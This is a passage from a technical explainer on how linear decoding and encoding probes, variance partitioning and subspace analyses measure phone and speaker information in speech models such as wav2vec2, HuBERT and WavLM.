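A successful probe can give a large weight to a dimension that contains no signal, so the largest weights may not show where a structure lies. Suppose one dimension contains the phone signal plus a disturbance from the speaker's voice, and a second contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the phone signal perfectly. The probe's weights are 1 and −1, equal in size, although the second dimension by itself contains no information about the phone.

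*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example where the channel without signal gets the larger weight. Two classes have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 in the first measurement channel and 0 in the second. The noise variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance is −0.30, so when noise raises the first channel it tends to lower the second. The best weights for separating the classes are in the ratio 1 to 2, because adding twice the second channel offsets much of the noise in the first.

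By the formulas above, the first channel alone allows an accuracy of 93.1%, and the two together allow 99.0%. The share of variance due to the class falls from 69% for the first channel to 66% for both, because the second channel adds noise but no difference between the classes. An extra dimension can therefore make a structure easier to decode and also reduce its share of the variance.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to avoid misreading the weights. They interpret each channel by its covariance with the probe's output instead of its weight. The second channel has a covariance of −0.30 with the first and a variance of 0.15, so its covariance with the output is 1 × (−0.30) + 2 × 0.15 = 0. This correctly shows that the second channel has no linear relation to the class.

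Small weights are no more reliable than large ones. When two dimensions contain the same signal, a probe may need only one of them. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) point out in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that a penalty favouring few non-zero weights can make the choice arbitrary. The other dimension then gets a weight of zero even though it is just as informative.

More data would not solve the problem. Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup (2017), in *The right tool for the right question*, worked out the weights for an imaginary brain experiment with unlimited data. A one-unit increase in a stimulus changes four brain variables by 1, −2, 1 and 2. Regressing each variable on the stimulus (the encoding direction) recovers these numbers. A decoder that predicts the stimulus from all four variables has weights of ½, 0, 0 and 0, because the last three add no information about the stimulus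 beyond what the first provides. Without the first variable, the weights on the other three become −1/7, −1/7 and 1/7, so the third variable has a negative weight even though the stimulus increases it.

In a speech model, deleting the dimensions with the largest probe weights might remove some that contain no phone signal and leave others that contain it.

### Assumptions that real activations break

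Real activations would give different numbers from these examples, but the two measures would diverge for the same reason. The second example is the least realistic because it has equal noise in every dimension. Mohamed and colleagues measured how evenly the frame representations spread over the dimensions, using a score that is 1 for a perfectly even spread and close to 0 when a few directions hold most of the variance. Their scores ranged from nearly 0 to 0.18. The representations therefore vary far more in some directions than in others, as in the first example, but this does not show that phones differ mainly in the low-variance directions.

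Noise is also unlikely to have the same covariance for every phone. A vowel, for example, may vary with the speaker's voice in ways that an "s" does not. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) explains that when the covariances differ, the error rate has no exact formula of this kind. The best boundary between two classes is then generally curved. The formula for the share changes only slightly, to use the average of the two traces.

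The noise may not be normally distributed either. Allefeld and Haynes note that a linear boundary remains optimal for a wider family, the elliptical distributions, which can have more or fewer extreme values than the normal. But Φ no longer gives the exact accuracy when the noise is not normal. A phone with two distinct pronunciations, such as the "p" of "peak" and of "speak", could form two clusters and so fall outside this family. The share depends only on averages and variances, whatever the shape of the distribution.

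There are many more than two phones, and some are more common than others. If one of two classes makes up only 10% of the frames, the factor ¼ in the share becomes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the same difference between averages explains less variance. Rare phones therefore contribute little to the explained variance even when they are easy to recognise.

Finally, the formula gives the accuracy of the best possible linear probe, calculated from the exact values of δ and Σ, but a real probe has to learn its weights from labelled frames. For 768 dimensions, Σ has 295,296 distinct entries, and Fang and colleagues note that its usual estimate has no inverse when there are far fewer examples than dimensions. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by using roughly 184,000 training frames, though the frames are not all independent. When data are scarce, ridge regression's penalty on large weights can also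 reduce a probe's accuracy, because a small difference in a low-variance direction needs a large weight to affect the output. A real probe may therefore miss some structure that is decodable according to the formula.

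## How does an encoding probe measure a structure's contribution?

An encoding probe measures a property's contribution by how much worse it predicts the representations when that property is left out. Neuroscientists developed this approach for brain recordings, and Shen and colleagues adapted it to speech and text models in 2026.

### From brain scans to neural networks

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2008 experiment in which people looked at grey-scale photographs in a scanner. The researchers converted each photograph into a list of numbers giving the strength of striped patterns at different positions, angles and scales. They used linear regression to predict each voxel's activity from these numbers, and tested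 the predictions on new photographs. A later analysis of the same data added a second regression, which predicted the activity from the type of scene. The striped patterns predicted activity well in early visual areas, and the type of scene predicted it well in higher visual areas.

Both regressions predict voxel activity, so their scores are on the same scale, unlike decoding scores for different properties. Naselaris and colleagues also argue that only encoding can give a complete description of a brain area. Once a set of features predicts all the activity except the noise, other features can't explain anything more. But perfectly decoding one set of features doesn't show how many other sets could be decoded just as well.

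The argument carries over to speech models, except that a trained model normally produces the same vectors each time it processes the same sentence. A brain's response varies slightly between repetitions, and this noise keeps even a perfect encoding model below an R² of 1. In a speech model, the variance that an encoding probe leaves unexplained comes instead from structure that the chosen features omit or contain in a form the regression cannot use.

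Researchers were slow to use encoding probes on artificial networks. In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) noted that the vast majority of probes were decoders. They recommended encoders for comparing how well several feature sets correspond to a network's internal representations. If phonetic features predict a layer better than syntactic ones, they argued, the layer is closer to a phonetic processor than to a syntactic one. They proposed this approach without reporting experiments, and warned that a much more complex feature set will probably fit better regardless of what the network represents.

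### The five feature sets

Shen and colleagues describe each frame of speech with five sets of numbers. For a frame near the start of "dog" in "the dog slept by the door", the probe might receive the following:

| Feature set | Contents | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the sound, including loudness, pitch and the resonances of the vocal tract | Pitch, loudness and 23 other values |
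| Phonetics | A probability for each phone | "d" 0.8, "t" 0.1, the rest close to 0 |
| Speaker | One entry for each speaker | 1 for this speaker, 0 for all others |
| Syntax | Part of speech, grammatical relation, depth of the word in the syntax tree, depth of the whole tree, position of the word, number of words | Noun, subject, 1, 3, 2, 6 |
| Lexicon | 100 numbers representing the word | The vector for "dog" |

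The speaker set uses one-hot encoding, which turns a label into a list of zeros with a single 1. This lets a regression give each speaker a separate weight without treating speaker 20 as twice speaker 10. Part of speech and grammatical relation use the same encoding. The word vectors in the lexicon set come from fastText, which learns from written text to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Since "dog" has the same fastText vector in every sentence, the lexicon set contains no information about how the word is used in a particular sentence.

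### Fitting, removing and refitting

The encoding probe uses the same roughly 230,000 LibriSpeech frames as the decoding probes. As before, a fifth are held out for testing, and every speaker appears in both the training and test sets. For the text model BERT, Shen and colleagues used up to 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each utterance, about 180,000 in all.

Ridge regression finds one weight per feature and a constant for each of a layer's 768 dimensions. Cross-validation sets the strength of the penalty on large weights to one of nine values between 0.001 and 100,000. The regression only adds effects together, so a given change in the phone probabilities shifts the prediction by the same amount whoever is speaking. If one speaker pronounces "r" unusually and the acoustic measurements do not capture the difference, its effect on the representation remains unexplained.

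The score on the test frames is the unexplained variance,

UV = SSres / SStot = 1 − R²,

where SSres is the sum of squared errors and SStot is the sum of squared distances from the mean. A lower UV therefore means a better prediction.

Next, the researchers remove one feature set and fit a new regression to the remaining four, tuning the penalty again. The ablation gap is

UV without the set − UV with all five sets.

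Refitting the regression without the phone features lets the remaining features explain any variance they share with the phone features. The gap in explained variance between the two regressions therefore measures what only the phone features contribute. Deleting the phone weights from the first regression without refitting would also remove information that the acoustic measurements could have provided.

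They repeat the procedure for every layer and also remove some sets in pairs. The gaps for different sets all measure shares of the same variance, so the contribution of phones, for example, can be compared with that of speakers.

### An example with phones and speakers

Suppose that four regressions on one layer give these invented results:

| Features in the probe | UV | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All five sets | 0.50 | 0.50 |
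| All except phonetics | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| All except speaker | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| All except phonetics and speaker | 0.78 | 0.22 |

Removing the phone probabilities raises the unexplained variance (UV) by 0.20, and removing the speaker labels raises it by 0.04. Each increase is that set's unique contribution, the variance that no other set in the probe can explain. By this measure, phones contribute five times as much as speakers, even if a decoding probe were more accurate for speakers than for phones.

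Removing both the phone probabilities and the speaker labels raises UV by 0.28, which is 0.04 more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. Either set can explain this extra 0.04, so when only one is removed, the other still explains it. Single ablations therefore don't count it in either set's contribution.

Of the layer's variance, 0.20 is now explained only by phones, 0.04 only by speakers and 0.04 by either. The other three feature sets explain another 0.22, and 0.50 remains unexplained. The 0.22 may include variance that phones could also explain, since the acoustic measurements carry much of the same information. The unique contribution of phones therefore depends on which other features are in the probe.

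Analysts could credit the shared 0.04 to phones, which would raise their contribution to 0.24, or to speakers, which would double theirs to 0.08. The regression results don't support one choice over the other. Overlap can also hide a structure's contribution completely. If an analyst entered the phone probabilities twice under different names, removing either copy would leave UV unchanged, however much of the layer the probabilities explained.

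### The general formulas

Statisticians call this division variance partitioning. Let A and B be the two feature sets of interest and O all the others in the probe. Then

unique(A) = R²(A, B, O) − R²(B, O)

unique(B) = R²(A, B, O) − R²(A, O)

shared(A, B) = R²(A, O) + R²(B, O) − R²(O) − R²(A, B, O).

In the example, the shared part is 0.46 + 0.30 − 0.22 − 0.50 = 0.04. If there are no other features, R²(O) is zero and the last formula becomes R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A, B).

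de Heer, Huth and colleagues (2017), in *The Hierarchical Cortical Organization of Human Speech Processing*, applied the method to fMRI recordings of seven people listening to stories. They used three feature sets: 80 numbers for the sound spectrum, 22 for the movements that produce each phoneme (articulation) and 985 for the meanings of words. A full division among three sets needs seven regressions, one for each set, each pair and all three together. The part that all three sets can explain is

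R²(A, B, O) + R²(A) + R²(B) + R²(O) − R²(A, B) − R²(A, O) − R²(B, O).

The number of regressions roughly doubles with each additional set and reaches 31 for five sets. An analyst interested in only one pair needs just four regressions if the other sets stay in the probe throughout, as in the example.

A single ablation can miss much of what a feature set explains, as the results of de Heer and colleagues show. In the auditory cortex, the spectrum, articulation and word meaning each explained a similar amount of variance on their own. But the spectrum, word meaning or both could also explain a large part of what articulation explained. Articulation would therefore seem much less important if judged only by its unique contribution than if tested alone. The overlap may come from correlations in natural speech, or from the slowness of the fMRI signal, which makes brief events such as phonemes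 hard to separate.

### When the shared part is negative

The subtraction can also give a negative number for the shared part. De Heer and colleagues attribute their negative values to overfitting and chance variation. For example, when they added the 985 meaning features to a smaller set, the combined regression sometimes predicted new data worse than a regression on one of the two sets alone. They corrected the negative values by shifting the seven R² values by the smallest amounts that made every part of the variance at least zero.

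However, a negative shared part can also arise without any error. Suppose one dimension of a speech model tracks intonation, the rise and fall of the voice relative to the speaker's average pitch. The acoustic set contains only absolute pitch, which is the sum of the speaker's average and the intonation. If these two vary independently and with equal variance, pitch alone explains half the variance of the dimension. Speaker labels alone explain none, because the dimension has the same average for every speaker. Pitch and labels together explain all of it, because the regression can use the labels to subtract each speaker's average from the pitch. The shared part is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5.

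Removing the speaker labels would raise UV from 0 to 0.5, a large ablation gap, although nobody could identify the speaker from this dimension. The labels help only by correcting another feature. An ablation gap therefore measures how much a feature set improves the prediction when added to the other sets, which can be more than the information the representation contains about the property. Comparing the gap with the R² of the speaker labels alone would reveal the problem in this case.

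### The share of what is left

The ablation gap is a share of the layer's total variance. Another measure, the coefficient of partial determination, divides the gap by the variance that the other features leave unexplained:

partial R²(A) = (UV without A − UV with all sets) / UV without A.

In the example, phones have a coefficient of 0.20/0.70 = 29% and speakers have one of 0.04/0.54 = 7%. Within one layer, the gap and the coefficient rank the feature sets in the same order, because every gap is measured from the UV of the same full probe. They can disagree across layers or models. If removing the speaker labels raises UV from 0.01 to 0.05 in another layer, the gap is again 0.04 but the coefficient is 80%. The labels explain the same small share of the variance in both layers, but in the second layer that share is most of what the other features leave unexplained.

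In this literature, "partial R²" can mean either the coefficient defined here or, as de Heer and colleagues use it, the size of one part of the variance, such as the 0.20 for phones.

### Checks on the procedure

Removing a feature set also gives the regression fewer inputs, and this alone might affect UV. To test this, Shen and colleagues repeated the speaker experiment for the base and SID-tuned models, but shuffled a feature set's values across frames instead of removing the set. A frame from "dog" might receive the phone probabilities of a frame from "slept". This kept the number of inputs the same, but the shuffled values no longer matched the speech. UV was close to its value when the set was removed, for every layer and feature combination.

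This result rules out the smaller number of inputs as the main cause of the gaps. The result is also expected, since useless inputs do little harm to a regression trained on about 184,000 frames. The researchers used a single random seed for this comparison. The comparison also does not correct for differences in richness between feature sets of different sizes, and these differences affect the rankings.

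The random choice of frames is another source of error. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten more seeds for wav2vec2-base and for BERT. The 95% confidence intervals for the average differences in UV were less than 0.002 wide, so the example's gap of 0.04 would be more than twenty times that width. All the seeds draw on the same collection of audiobooks, so the intervals don't account for how the results might differ with other speakers or spontaneous conversation.

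Shen and colleagues also tested how much the feature sets overlap by trying to identify the speaker from the other features. A linear classifier was right 6.1% of the time with the acoustic measurements, 0.8% with the phone probabilities and 7.1% with both, against a baseline of about 0.4%. They conclude that the acoustics of a single frame contain almost no speaker characteristics. But 6.1% is about fifteen times the baseline, and the overlap could be substantial even if accuracy is low. For example, pitch might separate most men from most women, and so explain some of the variance due to speakers, without identifying many individuals. Removing the two sets together is a more direct test because it measures their overlap in the representation itself.

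### Partitioning the brain's response to a podcast

Variance partitioning can also compare how well a speech model's representations and simpler features predict something else, such as brain activity. Several studies had found that speech models predict brain activity well, and that later layers predict it better. In *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Explain and Enhance the Brain Encoding Performance*, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) investigated which properties of speech account for this success. Their regressions predict brain activity, with the representations of Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM as one of the inputs.

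The recordings came from nine patients with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted in their brains and listened to a 30-minute podcast excerpt. The researchers used data from 1,268 electrodes, with four measurements per second. They compared the speech models with six sets of features: the sound spectrum, patterns of change in the spectrum, the presence of speech, phones, syntax and word meaning. For meaning, they had GPT-4 answer 56 yes/no questions about each word, such as whether it involves a personal value or belief, with three amounts of preceding text.

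They used banded ridge regression, which chooses a separate penalty for each feature set. With a single penalty, as in the probe of Shen and colleagues, the strong shrinkage that a large set needs may suppress a small but useful set. But de Heer and colleagues got similar results with a single penalty and with a method that preserves separate ones, and kept the single penalty because it tended to give smaller errors in the partitioning.

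Suppose a speech model explains 10% of the variance at one electrode, the six feature sets explain 9%, and the model and features together explain 10.5%. The shared part is 10 + 9 − 10.5 = 8.5%, or 85% of what the speech model explains. In the actual data, this proportion was above 95% in the earliest layers and above 75% in the last ones. Much simpler features therefore explain most of the variance that the speech models do. The total explained variance was small at most electrodes, many of which lay outside the areas that respond to speech. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged only about 0.07, but reached about 0.7 at the best electrodes.

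Shimizu and colleagues also calculated the reverse proportion, the share of each feature set's explained variance that a speech model also explains. For the sound spectrum, HuBERT's share fell from 90% at layer 0 to a low of 61% in later layers. For phones, all three models reached 95% or 96% in the middle to late layers. The shares for syntax and meaning rose more gradually and peaked later. The later layers thus gain linguistic information that helps predict the brain's response, but lose some information about the sound.

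A share can stay fairly stable while its contents change. Whisper's share for the spectrum, measured over half a second of sound, fell only from 79% to 71%. But tests with different window lengths showed that Whisper's later layers overlapped less with the most recent 0.05 seconds and more with the sound before that.

The researchers first calculated how much variance word meaning explained beyond the other five feature sets in part of Broca's area, a frontal-lobe region involved in language. They then added a speech model to the regression and measured how much of this unique contribution disappeared. Whisper accounted for 44.4% of it, WavLM for 38.8% and HuBERT for 36.7%. Some of this could reflect word frequency and predictability. When the researchers added these measures to the controls, the figures fell to 39.9%, 31.5% and 28.2%. The models still share a good deal with the meaning features,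 but the drop shows that a contribution that seems specific to one property can shrink once the analyst includes a correlated one.

The main analysis used only the last frame of each window. Averaging all twelve frames in each quarter of a second lowered the proportion that the six feature sets could explain by 5 to 6 percentage points, to between 72.5% and 80.0% in the layers tested.

These percentages describe only the part of a speech model's representations that helps to predict brain activity. A property could take up much of a layer without affecting the percentages if the electrodes did not respond to it. Shimizu and colleagues also stress that their analysis is correlational. A speech model and a set of phone labels can explain the same variance in the brain's response even if the model does not compute phones. Testing whether it does would require changing the model's components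 and measuring the effect.

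## Do phones and speakers rank the same under both measures?

Phones and speakers rank differently under the two measures in wav2vec2-base. At layer 12, a decoding probe identifies the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the phone with 46.3%. Yet the unexplained variance (UV) of an encoding probe rises more when the phone probabilities are left out than when the speaker labels are. Shen and colleagues found this in the first of their two case studies, which compares the base, ASR-tuned and SID-tuned versions of wav2vec2. The two measures differ even more in the tuned models.

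### Decoding accuracy from layer to layer

These are the balanced accuracies for the base model, in percent:

| Layer | Speaker | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7 | 39.9 |
| 1 | 58.5 | 44.0 |
| 2 | 67.5 | 50.1 |
| 3 | 70.4 | 55.6 |
| 4 | 69.8 | 63.1 |
| 5 | 50.1 | 69.7 |
| 6 | 45.7 | 69.8 |
| 7 | 47.3 | 69.0 |
| 8 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
| 9 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| 10 | 77.8 | 65.5 |
| 11 | 64.3 | 43.3 |
| 12 | 94.5 | 46.3 |

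The speaker probe is more accurate than the phone probe in layers 0 to 4 and 10 to 12, and less accurate in layers 5 to 9. The ranking would therefore depend on the layer even if the two scores shared a scale. Phone accuracy rises to about 70% by layer 5 and stays near there until layer 9. Speaker accuracy drops by almost 20 points between layers 4 and 5, starts to recover at layer 9 and is highest in the final layer.

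Other studies found a similar dip in the middle layers, but not always the high value at the end. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, probed wav2vec2 models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. Speaker accuracy peaked around layers 2 to 4, was lower in layers 5 to 9, and only sometimes peaked again in the last layer. They averaged the frames of each phone before probing, whereas Shen and colleagues used single frames.

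Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, averaged frames over whole utterances, which cancels much of the variation due to phones, and used a probe with a hidden layer. In most of their 11 models, speaker identification was most accurate in the early layers and less accurate towards the end, though accuracy rose again in the last layers of some large models. In wav2vec2-base, accuracy peaked at layer 9, at 81.6% on about 23,600 validation utterances. The layer where a voice is easiest to decode seems to depend on how researchers pool the frames and which probe they use.

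The drop at layer 11 may have little to do with phones or voices. Accuracy falls there for both probes, by 13.5 points for speakers and 22.2 points for phones. Gubian and colleagues saw the same drop in the English model and a worse one in the French model, where speaker accuracy in the last two layers fell below that of an untrained network. They checked whether the vectors at layer 11 had unusual lengths. The phone averages became almost equal in length in the French model, but the English model showed no major change. They have no explanation for the drop but suspect a peculiarity of the wav2vec2 architecture.

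### Removing phones, acoustics and speaker labels

Shen and colleagues plot the encoding probe's results but don't tabulate them, so the sizes of the gaps are approximate, though their order is clear. At every layer of the base model, removing either the acoustic measurements or the phone probabilities left UV higher than removing the speaker labels did. By this measure, acoustics and phonetics each contribute more to the representations than speaker identity does. But speakers ranked above phones on the decoding scores in eight of the thirteen layers.

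The speaker labels rank last despite having 251 inputs, one for each speaker in the recordings, compared with 25 for acoustics. These inputs let the regression add a fixed vector for each speaker, which amounts to predicting how that speaker's average frame differs from everyone else's.

The ASR-tuned model had the same order at every layer, but the gap for speaker labels was smaller than in the base model. In the upper layers, the gap for phonetics was larger than in the base model and the gap for acoustics was smaller. Decoding accuracy changed in the same direction, as phone accuracy stayed high to the last layer instead of dropping and speaker accuracy fell towards the later layers. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, since a recogniser has to output the same letters whoever is talking.

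The two measures therefore show the same effect of tuning for transcripts, but they differ on how much speaker information remained. The speaker probe still beat its baseline in the top layers of the ASR-tuned model, but the speaker labels contributed very little to reconstructing those layers. The baseline is only about 0.4%, so a probe can beat it with low accuracy. Shen and colleagues trust comparisons of one feature set across models more than rankings of different sets within a model, because a set's size and richness affect its gap.

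It makes sense that the two models differ near the top. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) compared each layer of wav2vec2-base before and after tuning on 960 hours of transcribed speech. It used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted sums of one set of variables that correlate strongly with weighted sums of another. The last few layers changed the most. Replacing the last one to three layers with random weights before tuning lowered the word error rate, especially with only ten minutes of transcribed speech. Those layers had apparently learned little in self-supervised training that was useful for transcription.

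Tuning may also explain an apparent contradiction between studies. Mohamed and colleagues found that speakers were harder to decode from the later layers of wav2vec2 and a related model, data2vec, than from untrained networks. Shen and colleagues decoded speakers with 94.5% accuracy from the last layer of wav2vec2-base. But Mohamed and colleagues list their wav2vec2 and data2vec models as "base-960h", and Shen and colleagues use "wav2vec2-base-960h" for their ASR-tuned model. If Mohamed and colleagues used tuned versions, we would expect the low accuracies. This is a guess, because the label could also refer to the 960 hours of untranscribed audio used in the first stage of training.

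### The model tuned to identify speakers

The SID-tuned model resembled the base model in its lower layers. From about layer 7 upwards, removing the acoustic measurements or the phone probabilities barely raised UV. In layers 9 to 12, the full probe left very little variance unexplained, but removing the speaker labels raised UV to close to 1.

A UV close to 1 means that the four remaining feature sets together explained almost none of the variance. Phonetics alone therefore cannot explain much of the variance in these layers, and its small contribution is not due to overlap with another feature set.

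The phone probe nevertheless had what Shen and colleagues call "non-trivial accuracy" in the same layers. Its accuracy dropped further than in the base model but stayed above the majority baseline. Shen and colleagues conclude that the top layers are almost exclusively dedicated to speaker identity, "to the exclusion of any other information". The quoted phrase is too strong, because phones are still decodable from these layers even though they account for a negligible share of the variance.

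A linear probe can still decode phones from a layer whose variance is almost entirely explained by speaker labels. These labels are the same for every frame of a person's speech, so the network must be producing nearly the same vector whatever that person is saying. Suppose a layer has a total variance of 100, with 5 from differences between the speakers' averages, 20 from phones and 75 from everything else that changes while one person talks. Suppose tuning then shrinks all the differences within each person's speech to a hundredth of their size without changing the speakers' averages. The variance due to phones falls to 0.002 and the rest of the variance within speakers falls to 0.0075. Speakers now account for 99.8% of the variance and phones for 0.04%. But the differences between phones have shrunk by the same factor as the scatter around them, so the best linear phone probe would be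 as accurate as before, provided that voices and phones differ in separate directions.

The actual tuning was probably less uniform, because phone accuracy did fall. Part of the fall could also come from the probe, whose penalty on large weights makes tiny differences harder to decode.

Other kinds of classifiers show similar shrinkage. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that, over long training, the variation within each class kept shrinking relative to the differences between classes. The top layers that Shen and colleagues studied fit this pattern, with speakers as the classes, though they do not make this connection themselves.

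That study measured the collapse on the networks' own training examples. Similarly, Shen and colleagues tuned the SID model on the 100-hour part of LibriSpeech and took the frames for their probes from the same 100 hours. The probe's test frames therefore probably come from recordings that the speech model had already been trained to label by speaker. The base model was also trained on LibriSpeech, but without speaker labels. The collapse might be weaker on new recordings of the same people, and weaker still on speakers the model wasn't trained on.

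### Other models, and a speaker identifier that resembled its base

Shen and colleagues repeated the analysis on larger versions of wav2vec2 and HuBERT, on their ASR-tuned versions, and on WavLM, which has a similar design but is also trained to handle noise and overlapping voices. Because these networks have either 12 or 24 layers, the researchers compared layers by relative depth. The effect of ASR tuning held across architectures and sizes. WavLM broadly followed the pattern of the base models.

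Model size made some difference. UV fell sharply in the last two layers of the large wav2vec2 but not in those of the small one. The two sizes of HuBERT differed mostly in the early layers, where removing acoustics and speaker labels together raised UV much more in the large model.

The odd result came from a publicly released version of wav2vec2-base tuned for speaker identification (SID). It looked much like the base model, and speaker labels did not dominate as they did in Shen and colleagues' own SID-tuned model. They suggest that the difference may come from the training data, since the released model was trained on VoxCeleb and the probing experiment used LibriSpeech audiobooks, or from a different tuning procedure.

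The model's documentation supports the second reason. Hugging Face's *Wav2Vec2-Base for Speaker Identification* describes the model as a conversion of one built for SUPERB, a benchmark for speech models, and gives its accuracy as 0.7518. In *SUPERB*, Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021) report the same accuracy, 75.18%, for a system that kept wav2vec2-base frozen. They trained only a small addition, which takes a weighted sum of the layers, averages it over time and applies a linear classifier. If the released model is a faithful conversion, its transformer layers are the same as the base model's, and Shen and colleagues in effect measured the same network twice.

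Their comparison then doesn't show how tuning on VoxCeleb changes a representation, but it is a useful example of the gap between the two measures. Yang and colleagues' classifier identified the speaker correctly three times out of four, using layers in which speaker labels explain less variance than acoustics or phonetics. A small share of the variance was enough to identify speakers this well, although Shen and colleagues measured that share on different recordings.

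### Separate directions for phones and voices

Phone and speaker identity are easiest to decode from the same 768 numbers if they vary in different directions. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, tested whether they do in three older networks that learn by predicting upcoming frames. The test covered 40 speakers from LibriSpeech and 39 phones.

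They averaged the frames of each speaker, which gave 40 points, and the frames of each phone, which gave 39. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to each set of points. PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The leading directions span a speaker subspace for the speaker averages and a phone subspace for the phone averages.

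Liu and colleagues measured the similarity of two directions as the absolute value of their dot product, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the largest network, CPC-big, they matched each of the top 20 speaker directions with the closest phone direction. The similarity averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26. The closest of 39 random directions in 512 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.11, so the speaker and phone directions were almost as unrelated as random ones.

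If the subspaces are separate, deleting one should leave the other intact. Liu and colleagues collapsed each speaker direction v, a vector of length 1, by replacing every frame's representation z with

z′ = z − (zᵀv)v.

Collapsing a direction v sets the frame's position along v to zero and changes nothing else. Collapsing all 40 speaker directions in CPC-big raised the error rate of a speaker probe from 0.45% to 82.30%, but that of a phone probe only from 25.18% to 25.37%. Some speaker information remained, since guessing among 40 speakers would be wrong 97.5% of the time. In a separate test of whether two short sequences of sounds match, the error rate across speakers fell from 4.11% to 3.77%, so collapsing the speaker directions made phones slightly easier to compare.

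The method also worked on unfamiliar voices. Liu and colleagues instead collapsed 57 directions taken from 251 other speakers. The speaker probe's error rate rose to 65.52%, and the matching errors across speakers fell to 3.80%.

CPC-big is also an early case of the reversal that Shen and colleagues describe. Speakers were far easier to decode than phones, with a probe error rate of 0.45% compared with about 25%. To compare how much variation each accounted for, Liu and colleagues averaged the frames for each combination of speaker and phone and applied PCA to the averages. Of the 13 leading directions, ten aligned only with phone directions, and the last aligned only with a speaker direction. The second and third aligned with both and separated men from women. Phones therefore accounted for most of the large differences between the averages.

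This comparison avoids one problem with the wav2vec2 results, because the numbers of speakers and phones were almost equal. But it does not measure variation among frames of the same phone by the same speaker, because averaging removes it. Liu and colleagues found the result unsurprising, because the networks learn to tell sounds apart within one speaker's recordings. They found it harder to explain why the networks encode the speaker at all.

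### Cumulative residual variance

A table of similarities between directions is hard to reduce to one number. It also treats an overlap between two minor directions as seriously as one between two major ones. Mohamed and colleagues, among them the three authors of the earlier study, therefore introduced cumulative residual variance (CRV). To calculate it for phones with respect to speakers, they collapse the speaker directions one at a time, from largest to smallest, and record how much of the variance among the phone averages is left. They plot this against the share of speaker variance removed so far and take the area under the curve:

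CRV = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + λ₃r₃ + …,

where λₖ is the share of speaker variance along the k-th speaker direction and rₖ is the share of phone variance left after collapsing the first k. A value of 1 means that the two subspaces are exactly perpendicular.

Suppose the speaker averages vary in only two directions, with 80% of their variance in the first and 20% in the second. If collapsing the first direction removes 10% of the phone variance and collapsing the second removes another 30%, CRV is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. If the phone variance instead overlaps more with the first direction, so that collapsing the first removes 30% and collapsing the second removes another 10%, CRV falls to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68.

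All six trained models that Mohamed and colleagues tested scored high on a measure of how perpendicular their speaker and phone directions are. A large number of dimensions does not guarantee this. In an untrained CPC network, the two main speaker directions were strongly aligned with the two main phone directions. Untrained HuBERT had fairly high scores in its last layers, but they were still lower than those of the trained models.

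CRV does not measure how much of the variance phones or speakers account for. Moving every speaker's average ten times further from the centre would multiply the speaker variance by 100 but leave CRV unchanged, because the directions, the shares λₖ and the remaining phone variance would all stay the same. Two layers can therefore have the same CRV even if speakers account for 1% of the variance in one and 50% in the other. A high CRV helps explain why both phones and speakers can be decoded, but either could rank higher in an encoding probe.

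CRV does not fully explain decodability either. When Mohamed and colleagues pooled the layers of all the models, phone accuracy correlated more strongly with how evenly the phone averages spread over their own directions (a rank correlation of 0.94) than with CRV (0.54). Within CPC-big, however, the rank correlation between phone accuracy and CRV was 1.0. For most models, they found no significant relationship between speaker accuracy and the equivalent measures.

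### Other languages and neighbouring sounds

Liu and colleagues suggested that networks separate phones from speakers because anyone can say any sound, so the two vary independently in speech. Gubian and colleagues tested this idea with lexical tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words in languages such as Mandarin. They used recordings in five languages with the four wav2vec2 models mentioned above. Phone and speaker subspaces were largely perpendicular for every combination of model and language, whether or not the model had been trained on that language.

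Tones were less cleanly separated from speakers than phones were. This is plausible, because tones and voices both affect pitch. Tones and phones were most separated in Mandarin recordings, less in Vietnamese and least in Thai. These languages differ in how much they restrict which tones can go with which sounds. On a scale from 0 (no dependence) to 1, Gubian and colleagues measured the dependence between tones and syllable-final consonants as 0.002 in Mandarin, 0.134 in Vietnamese and 0.179 in Thai. This order matches the hypothesis that tones and phones are less separated when they depend more on each other, though with only three languages Gubian and colleagues call the evidence far from conclusive.

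The same arrangement lets one frame carry information about several sounds. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied the large versions of wav2vec2, HuBERT and WavLM. They took the middle frame of each phone and calculated, for example, a voicing vector, which is the average of the frames where the current phone is voiced, like "d", minus the average of those where it is voiceless, like "t". They then sorted the same frames by whether the previous phone was voiced and calculated a second vector, and did the same for the next phone and for phones two places away.

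If both vectors pointed the same way, we could not tell from the frame which of the two sounds was voiced. Choi and colleagues found that vectors for different positions were close to perpendicular in all three models and at all layers. In WavLM, the frames switched from the "next phone" vector to the "current phone" vector at the boundaries phoneticians marked by hand, so the positions depend on where the sounds begin and end rather than on a fixed number of milliseconds.

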